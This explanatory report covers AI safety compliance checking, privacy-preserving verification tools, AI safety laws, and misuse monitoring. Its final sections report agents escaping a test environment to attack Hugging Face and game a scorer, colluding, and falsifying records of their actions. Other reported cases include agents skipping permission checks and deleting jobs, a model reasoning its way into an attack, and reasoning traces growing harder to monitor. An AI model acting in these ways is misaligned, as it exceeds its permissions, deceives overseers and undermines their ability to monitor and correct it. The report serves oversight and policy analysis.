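# Checking AI Safety Compliance: Centralized Monitoring and Privacy-Preserving Verification

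## What is being checked, and who would have to see what?

AI safety compliance means building and running AI systems within rules that aim to prevent serious harm. These rules include laws, contract terms and AI companies' own published policies, and governments may one day add treaties. Much of the evidence needed to check compliance is private. People type medical questions and unreleased source code into chatbots, companies treat the design of their models as a trade secret, and states do not want rivals to learn what their data centres do.

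There are two broad ways to get evidence of compliance. Under centralized monitoring, one organisation can collect and read the content of many users. Content means what users type, what models answer, and the reasoning traces that models write before answering, which users often don't see. It excludes metadata such as times, volumes and account details. Under privacy-preserving verification, the party that claims to have followed a rule (the prover) gives the party that checks the claim (the verifier) evidence without handing over the underlying private data. Which approach is suitable depends on what the rule requires, and people use "compliance" for at least six different claims.

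### The parties

People often use AI through a business, such as a bank or a hospital, that has built a product on a model trained by another company, the developer. The model runs on machines owned by a cloud operator, which may be the developer itself or a separate company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the "frontier companies" that build general-purpose AI from the organisations that deploy it. It notes that deployers need tests in the setting where they use the system, but rarely get the information from the developer that such tests require.

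Checkers differ in how much they can demand to see. An outside evaluator tests models or inspects a company's practices, usually by invitation, and has to negotiate over what to look at. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything non-public. A regulator can compel answers within the limits of its statute, but a foreign government, which has the most reason to suspect a lie, cannot.

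"Private" can refer to the personal privacy of users or to the secrecy of companies and states. The same tools often protect both, but a check can protect one while compromising the other.

### Six claims

A developer may claim that it followed a safety process, for example that it assessed the risks before release and that someone with authority approved the result. The evidence is in the company's own files. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what auditors of leading developers may need, including board minutes, approval emails, incident reports and interviews with staff. This evidence involves trade secrets but few user conversations. Some proposals would have developers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that verifying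 in the near term that developers follow their safety cases would probably require inspectors to read the code, because less intrusive methods are immature.

Another claim to check is that a model passed a test. The checker needs the questions, the scoring rule, the answers and a way to establish which version of the model produced them. Whether the checker also needs to see inside the model depends on the test. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors, varying how much of the model's internals each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, more queries and more computing power helped more than access to the internals. The auditors did need that access to catch a developer passing off the response to one input as the response to another. For detecting lies in four large language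 models, access to one layer of the model's intermediate calculations provided most of the benefit, and more access did not always help with kinds of lie that were new to the auditor. Requiring full access for every test would therefore give checkers more access than some tests can use.

A passing result also goes out of date. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a result should cover only one version of a system in one setting, since the same model may draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another.

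One claim to check is that the provider is running the model it says it is. A provider might save money by substituting another, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy of the stated model, a variant with extra training, or a different model altogether. An outsider can send test questions and compare the answers with those of the genuine model. However, *CertClaim* (2026) explains that several such methods compare the service with the model in a single reference configuration. They may therefore wrongly flag an honest provider who changes the standing instructions or the sampling settings.

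A provider may also claim that its safeguards are switched on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents a way to attach a hardware-signed document to a chatbot's response as evidence that the response passed through a particular open-source filter. In the version for chat agents, the document includes the response but not the user's question. The document doesn't show how well the filter works.

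The claim that no user is causing serious harm differs from the others because it concerns what users do. Metadata can help, but a chemistry student and a would-be poisoner may have the same usage times and volumes, so the evidence has to come at least partly from content. No provider could ever prove the claim in its literal sense. A provider can show that it looks for certain harms by a certain method and acts on what it finds, which turns much of the claim into one about safeguards.

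Last, a company or a state may claim that no undeclared training is under way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification between states into confirming that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Small gaps in monitoring also matter. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives a rough calculation for a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. One per cent of that capacity is 10¹⁷ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in one proposed treaty, in about 100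 days.

| Claim | Least data a checker needs | Who holds it | Role of users' content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company followed a safety process | Dated plans, approvals, test reports and incident records; staff interviews | Developer | None, as a rule |
| The model passed a test | Test, scoring rule, answers, fingerprint of the tested version | Developer, outside evaluator | None |
| The stated model is running | Fingerprint of the approved model, plus a signed hardware report or answers to test questions | Developer, cloud operator | None, if the checker sends its own questions |
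| Safeguards are on | Fingerprint of the safeguard software, plus signed evidence that requests pass through it | Whoever runs the service, cloud operator | Software handles it; the checker need not see it |
| No user is causing serious harm | A harmful-or-harmless label for each request; the text itself where a label is in doubt | Whoever runs the service: developer or business customer | It is the evidence |
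| No undeclared training is under way | Chip inventory, declared workloads, independent readings of power or network traffic | Cloud operator, developer, chip maker | None, unless the checker reruns a sample of real work |

Users' text is itself the evidence in only one of the six rows, so there is strong reason to ask which claim a proposed monitoring system is meant to check before accepting that it must read conversations.

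The table understates what a suspicious checker would want. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) matches policy goals to minimum disclosures for training data, but verifying a disclosure can require more access than making it does. For example, a developer can describe the personal information in its training data, but a regulator may need the dataset itself to confirm the description. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels according to how much the auditor takes on trust. At the top level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

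### When monitoring becomes surveillance infrastructure

Monitoring need not involve people; a thermometer monitors a freezer. *Surveillance* (Lyon, 2022) defines surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" with the aim of influencing, managing, protecting or directing people. Surveillance in this sense can be benign, as when health officials trace an epidemic. Lyon adds that people can become visible without any operator paying attention to them, so a system that replaces human readers with software may still count as surveillance.

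A monitoring system becomes surveillance infrastructure when it combines four features. It collects data from everyone rather than just from suspects. Its operator can read the content. The records identify individual people. The operator can also change the system's purpose later without building anything new.

A chat service that stores every conversation under the customer's name has all four. A power meter on a data centre records neither content nor identities. The hard cases fall between these two. One example is a safety classifier, a program that labels content as harmful or harmless, which scans every request and then deletes it. It leaves no readable store, but an operator who can update the list of things it looks for could make it flag political dissent within the same day.

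Lawyers and sociologists call that drift "function creep". *The concept of function creep* (2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data-processing system properly does. The AI Now Institute gives the example of an employer that installs a system to control entry to its grounds and later uses it to track attendance or detect who is wearing a face mask. Privacy International's *The rise of the Surveillance Databases* cites a 2022 warning from the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights that biometric data may be used for purposes other than the one that justified collecting them, including unlawful tracking. Stored conversations raise the same concern, arguably more strongly, because unlike fingerprints they can record what a person was thinking about.

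### The basic tools

Most privacy-preserving checks combine a few tools. The simplest is the hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. This makes a hash useful as a commitment. A developer can publish the hash of its test results on Monday and show the results to an auditor on Friday. The auditor hashes them again, and if they have changed, the two hashes won't match. If the file is short or predictable, the developer must first mix in some random characters, or an outsider could hash every likely version and look for a match. A developer can also commit to thousands of records at once by combining their hashes in a tree with a single hash at the top. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*,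 an essay on the LessWrong forum, mentions cryptocurrency exchanges that use such trees to let customers confirm that the exchange has counted their balance, without seeing anyone else's.

A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes another that matches it. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, and only the holder of the secret key can make one. If an evaluator signs the sentence "model 9f3c scored 81 on test T", a customer can be sure that it came from the evaluator and that nobody has altered the score, but not that the evaluator ran the test honestly.

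A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an employer who needs to know whether a worker is "fit to work at heights". The worker's medical records are the hidden data, w, which cryptographers call the witness. The public part, x, contains the conclusion and information that ties it to this worker's file. A public checking program D takes both and returns 1 if the records support the conclusion. The prover then shows that some w exists for which D(x, w) = 1, and the employer never sees w. If the check depends on a physician's judgement, Chiesa and colleagues propose having the physician sign each answer, and the employer must trust that signature. According to Gloria Z, a proof of this kind for an AI model's output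 slows the work by several orders of magnitude.

Hardware offers a faster route. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated region of a chip whose contents should stay hidden even from the machine's operator. The chip hashes software as it loads and produces a signed report of the hash, backed by a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. In remote attestation, a phone or an auditor's computer uses this report to compare the hash with that of a published program before sending any data. Gloria Z describes somebody who runs a personal AI agent in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. The TEE should keep Amazon from reading the agent's data, but the agent sends its prompts to Anthropic's model Claude, which runs outside the TEE, so those prompts are not private from Anthropic. Attackers have also found ways into TEEs.

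Encrypted computation keeps data hidden while it is being processed, without relying on a special chip. In homomorphic encryption, a server calculates on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can read. In secure multi-party computation, several parties each hold a piece of the data that is meaningless on its own. Suppose three AI companies want to know their total number of safety incidents, but none will reveal its own number. A company with 4 incidents splits that number into random pieces, say 10, −9 and 3, keeps one and gives one to each of the other two companies. The other companies do the same with their numbers. Each company then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the true total.

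The total can still reveal information about a single company. If it is 13 on Monday and 14 on Tuesday, and everybody knows that only one company has reported since Monday, they can tell that this company had a new incident. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise to published figures. It guarantees that including or leaving out one contributor's data changes the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the publisher chooses ε in advance. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so a reader of the figure learns very little about any one contributor.

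### Structured transparency, applied to one log entry

Each tool protects something different, so a system that protects one kind of information can still leak another. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a framework for finding the leaks. Structured transparency means deciding who should learn what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge, and then enforcing those decisions. The framework has five parts, which the paper illustrates with a letter. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues) applies the same five parts to AI.

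In the kind of log that Gloria Z describes, a data centre declares each piece of work and records hashes instead of the raw text. One entry might read: 14:02, server 17, model 9f3c, input 41ab, output c07e, classifier label "harmless".

Input privacy means that someone can process information without being able to read it. An envelope provides this for a letter. The log contains hashes instead of the conversation itself, and if an auditor wants to run a second classifier on the original text, the classifier can run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

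Output privacy limits what the recipient of a result can work out from it. An auditor who receives only "one harmful request, server 17, 14:02" may still identify the user by matching the time against other records. A weekly count with random noise added would be safer.

Input verification establishes where the information came from. If the server's chip signs each entry and the operator cryptographically commits to the log every hour, the operator cannot change December's entries in March.

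Output verification establishes that the processing was correct, for example that model 9f3c, given input 41ab, produced output c07e. Trask and colleagues compare it to a wax seal. An auditor can pick entries at random and rerun them in a closed environment, a method known as recomputation.

Flow governance determines who can change the rules for sharing information. For the log, someone has to decide who may unseal the text behind an entry, on what grounds, and who may later change those grounds. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) proposes that user data stay confidential by default and that the service may disclose them to the provider or a third party only after recording the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a declaration that the user can inspect.

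Flow governance has to address the danger of a changed purpose. Cryptography can enforce a governance decision, but it cannot ensure that the decision is a good one. Trask and colleagues concede that a company could analyse its users' behaviour in perfectly encrypted form and still use the results to manipulate them.

The five parts also apply only to entries that exist. Gloria Z points out that the software that divides a machine among its tenants could start a second, unmonitored copy of a service beside the attested one. The second copy would leave no entries in the log, so every entry there would still pass inspection.

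## What do AI safety laws require a company to show?

The main AI safety laws passed by December 2026 mostly require companies to produce documents: safety plans, test results and incident reports. They rarely require anyone to read what users type. But some duties are hard to meet without monitoring content, and one bill in the US Congress would let inspectors see company records but does not specify whether those records include conversations.

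### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly requires logging for "high-risk" systems. These include tools for ranking job applicants, scoring creditworthiness and marking exams, as well as AI safety components in regulated products. An ordinary chatbot is not in this category. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its life. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and monitoring how the system works in use.

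For most systems, the article doesn't require the log to contain the text or images the system processed. A tool that ranks CVs could record the time, the software version, an applicant number, the score and whether the recruiter overrode it. The CV could stay in the employer's files.

Remote biometric identification, which matches people's faces or other bodily features against a database from a distance, has stricter rules. The log must include the input that produced a match, the times of use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. In this case the law requires storing content and having a person look at it, but only when the system finds a match.

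Articles 19 and 26 require companies that supply or use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Authorities can demand the logs if they give reasons. They can also get the technical documentation, the training and test data and, as a last resort, the source code. Article 78 limits their requests to data that is "strictly necessary".

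The logging duties were due to start in August 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. There is therefore no enforcement record yet to show how much detail regulators will expect in an "event".

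Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. Article 53 requires them to "draw up and keep up-to-date the technical documentation of the model", including its test results. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, secure the models, and "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents. Neither article requires developers to keep a log of conversations.

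The Code of Practice for these developers, published in 2025, comes closer to addressing content. It is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way of showing compliance. Signatories with systemic-risk models agree to keep monitoring them after release. The Code gives examples of methods they can choose from, including user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, privacy-preserving logging, and monitoring of reasoning traces that outsiders cannot see.

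### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those above the revenue threshold must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their own internal use of models.

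New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents "within seventy-two hours". Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it close to California's law. Illinois has also passed a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) attributed the emphasis on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that put more weight on liability.

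None of this requires a California or New York developer to read conversations, but a developer's own published framework can create that duty. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework. If the company promises there that software will scan every biology question and staff will review the suspicious ones, it is legally required to do both. It can drop the promise later, but it must publish the change and a justification.

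The state laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), pointed out that an early federal draft omitted this type of incident. Developers can report such deception only if they notice it, and the evidence may be in a reasoning trace or a record of the model's actions. The reporting duty doesn't specify how thoroughly they must look, so a company that monitors less will find fewer incidents and may appear safer than a more careful competitor.

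California also has limited ways to check what companies tell it. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers, but does not require an outside audit.

### The proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills as they stood on 4 December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. States could keep stronger laws.

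In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill repeats California's duty to write, follow and publish a framework, and adds two outside checks. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their framework. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and the company's risk monitoring were good enough, and to report to the government at least every six months.

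The verifier would be entitled to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for its work. Its report would have to describe any important restrictions the developer placed on its access. The verifier would be in a much stronger position than the researchers whose investigation of OpenAI's 2026 break-in followed seven agreed questions.

The access clauses neither include nor exclude users' conversations. A verifier could have a good reason to ask for them, such as finding out what a safety classifier misses by reading a sample of the conversations it passed as harmless. The developer could impose security rules on an annual auditor, such as a ban on taking notes, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. For the licensed verifier, the listed grounds are trade secrets and confidential business information.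 Neither list includes users' privacy, so a developer that wanted to protect its users would have to argue that the conversations were unnecessary for the assessment or counted as its own confidential information.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that train more powerful successors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, which is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

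In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. He announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent verification organisations for the testing. Testers can write their own questions for tests before a first public release, since the public has not yet had any conversations with the model.

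Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators based inside the companies would test models before the companies released them or used them internally, and the models would have to meet government standards. The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, had promised safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers in their November outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

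The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, powers over the pace of AI development. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much it puts into developing them. Test scores and records of computing power could provide evidence of compliance with either limit. CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which is harder to document. A log might record that an engineer clicked "approve" 400 times in a day. To find out whether the engineer understood what the AI was doing, an inspector might need to see the instructions, the AI's output and perhaps its reasoning traces. This material would be the company's own, and much of it would be secret, but it need not include the public's conversations.

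Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable, since most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Outside checks may start sooner because the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### Data protection law

European law limits the evidence a company can collect about people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of processing it, a principle called data minimisation. A second principle, purpose limitation, requires an organisation to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not later use it in ways incompatible with them.

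The GDPR requires a company to explain why it needs each kind of data and to delete the data when the need ends. Safety logging is in tension with both requirements, because investigators often can't tell in advance which records will matter, which is a reason to keep everything. For example, a question about fertiliser may look innocent in March but become important in July, after an explosion.

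The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and regulators can reconcile the two in several ways, including by reading the AI Act's logging duty narrowly. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only as much as the obligation requires. A duty to record "events" therefore doesn't by itself justify storing the full text of every exchange.

A company that wants to store more will often rely on its "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained how this applies to AI in Opinion 28/2024. The company must identify a lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary to serve it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned. Processing is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well, so better privacy-preserving checks would weaken the legal case for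 collecting conversations centrally.

Regulators also limit how long organisations keep logs and what they use them for. In 2021, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended a general retention period of six months to a year for logs of who has accessed personal data. Its security guidance lists counting employees' working hours as an example of misusing such logs.

Replacing names and text in a log with codes helps, but data protection law may still apply. A company that can link the codes to customers still holds personal data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a case under the parallel rules for EU institutions, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. An outside auditor who receives only hashes might therefore have fewer legal duties than the company that produced them.

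A law that made providers keep everyone's conversations would probably face a challenge in the same court. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck down a directive that required telecom companies to store the metadata, but not the content, of everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years. In *Schrems* (2015), it held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy.

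| Duty | Evidence required | Must anyone read content? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: logging by high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Automatic record of events, kept for at least six months | No, except to confirm matches in remote biometric identification |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Technical documentation and test results; for systemic-risk models, also risk assessments and incident reports | No general duty; investigating an incident may require it |
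| California's SB 53 | Published framework, report on each new model, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Only if the company's own framework promises it |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Only if the company's own framework promises it |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Framework, incident reports, annual audit; verifier's report every six months for the largest developers | Not stated; a verifier could ask to |
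| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent assessment and government approval before release | Not for tests before a first release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government tests before internal or public use, incident reports, evidence of human oversight | Not for the tests; checking oversight may require the company's internal records |

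## Does catching misuse require reading conversations and reasoning?

Laws rarely require AI companies to read what their customers type, but some companies believe they cannot catch serious misuse without storing it. In August 2026 Anthropic defended a plan to store business customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. In its latest risk report, quoted in the Axios article *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the plan would be unpopular and might lose it business, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

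A company that expects to lose customers over a safety measure probably believes the measure is necessary. Whether it is depends on the type of misuse and on who does the reading. Software does nearly all of the reading, and people see only a small fraction of the material.

### Why one request may not be enough

An attacker can divide harmful work into requests that each look harmless. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A system administrator might ask either question, but the two together are more suspicious. A safety classifier that keeps no record of earlier requests can't assess them together.

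OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the cases of people who coordinate across several accounts or repeatedly probe a model's safeguards. Examples in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* include state espionage and campaigns to steal data and demand a ransom for it.

If the evidence of misuse lies in the connection between Monday's question and Thursday's, some trace of Monday's question has to be kept until Thursday. This doesn't mean the provider must keep the full text, or keep it where its staff can read it. OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that some trace has to be kept, and is testing a system that it says would prevent its staff from reading the text.

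Stolen credentials are a second reason to look at more than one request. Business customers connect their software to a model with an API key, a long password that identifies the account. A thief who uses a hospital's key to attack the hospital's own systems looks like a paying customer, and the main clue is that the hospital has never behaved like this before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic has seen such attacks and caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time. Here, monitoring protects the same customers whose privacy it reduces. But "several" doesn't show how common these cases are, and some of the comparison with past behaviour could use metadata alone.

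Companies' accounts of misuse they have stopped show which data was useful. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming tool, for data theft and extortion. The tool scanned thousands of entry points to private networks, kept track of stolen passwords and analysed the stolen data to improve the extortion strategy. Anthropic could reconstruct this stage by stage only from the content of the sessions. The metadata might have shown a very busy account, but a hard-working programmer's account would look the same.

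Finding known illegal images requires much less access than reading conversations and reasoning. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic made 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material after software matched uploaded files with the fingerprints of known images. It made another 2,018 after a classifier flagged material that matched no known fingerprint. Software can check each upload separately, without keeping anyone's other conversations.

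In another case, Anthropic learned of misuse through a tip from outside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the tip, in April 2026, led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. Content became useful afterwards, when the company reviewed the logs to confirm its view that the risk was low, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

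None of this shows what the new storage rule adds. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but the rule applies to the more powerful Mythos class, which includes Fable. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions one Mythos-class case, which involved distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). The near-absence of Mythos-class cases could mean that the stronger safeguards worked, that few criminals had access, or that Anthropic missed some cases.

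### When the AI itself goes wrong

Sometimes the AI does harm even though the user has done nothing wrong. An agent, an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, may take hundreds of steps that each look reasonable. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps going after the user has told it to stop. Nobody could recognise that failure by looking only at the last step, because the step is wrong only in light of the earlier instruction. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists incidents from 2026 in which agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. It argues that developers shouldn't make these systems more capable in ways that make them harder for people to scrutinise.

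Without records, investigators may be unable to confirm what an AI agent was trying to do. In one episode in Anthropic's risk report, an employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this.

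In another case, a faulty setting at Anthropic turned off the classifiers that block help with biological weapons for about 50,000 contractors who give feedback on Claude's answers. The problem lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and the setting also turned off the record of what those classifiers would have flagged. Because Anthropic had kept transcripts, it could still search them with a newer model. The search flagged 62, excluding those from deliberate safety tests, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

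The most detailed example is the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research. They used more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning.

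The messages showed that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already active there when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

OpenAI initially reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. From the transcripts, however, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. The agents' reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined anyway, partly to help the other agents.

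If agents steal answers, a company can restrict access to the answers, but if they have learned to fool whatever grades them, restricting access won't fix the problem, which probably lies in their training.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions, though only in small tests as far as the investigators could tell. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their reasoning, where they sometimes discussed the falsification openly.

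The investigators also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so they handed most of the analysis to AI, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

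These transcripts explained the attack only after it was over. Hugging Face had cut the agents off by 13 July, more than two weeks before the investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI. Stored transcripts can also go unread. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that an incident involving Anthropic's models in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its test transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed its own failure.

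Nearly all of this evidence came from companies' own tests, staff and contractors. There is a strong case for keeping detailed records of internal agents, which can expose trade secrets but have little effect on the public's privacy. The same argument doesn't apply to records of private conversations, such as a patient asking a chatbot about a rash.

### What reasoning traces add

Reasoning traces can reveal why a model acted. Casar's letter quotes Anthropic's account of a test in which its Mythos 5 model considered publishing a software package. The model correctly worked out that publishing it would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. An investigator who saw only the published package could not tell whether the model had reasoned this way, attacked deliberately, or never considered whether the attack would be real.

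OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found in a set of tests that monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. Longer reasoning also made models easier to monitor.

A reasoning trace is text that a model has learned to write because doing so helped it produce good answers, and it doesn't record everything that happens inside the model. Training can also change what the trace contains. If a company rewards a model partly for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Companies try to avoid this and sometimes fail. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimates that reasoning accidentally influenced the rewards in 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. On his reading, Anthropic believes that this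 leak of reasoning into the rewards substantially damaged the monitoring of Mythos Preview's reasoning. The company had previously thought it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more.

The outlook has worsened during 2026. In March OpenAI found that its reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning traces, even when told that someone was monitoring them, and that additional training reduced this control. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026), published in November, was less reassuring. Wang and colleagues measured how well models can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Improvement in either makes models harder to monitor. Better basic training and some changes in model design improved the ability to work without written reasoning.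 Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute, which examines models before release, similarly reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems monitorable.

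Developers may be able to slow or partly reverse the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a training method that encourages a model to keep as much information as possible about its eventual output in its reasoning. The method restored much of the value of reasoning traces that earlier training had degraded. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of undamaged models on three benchmarks. But a company would have to choose to use it, and informative traces are not enough for this kind of monitoring to work. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold, including that the monitor recognises harm when it reads about it.

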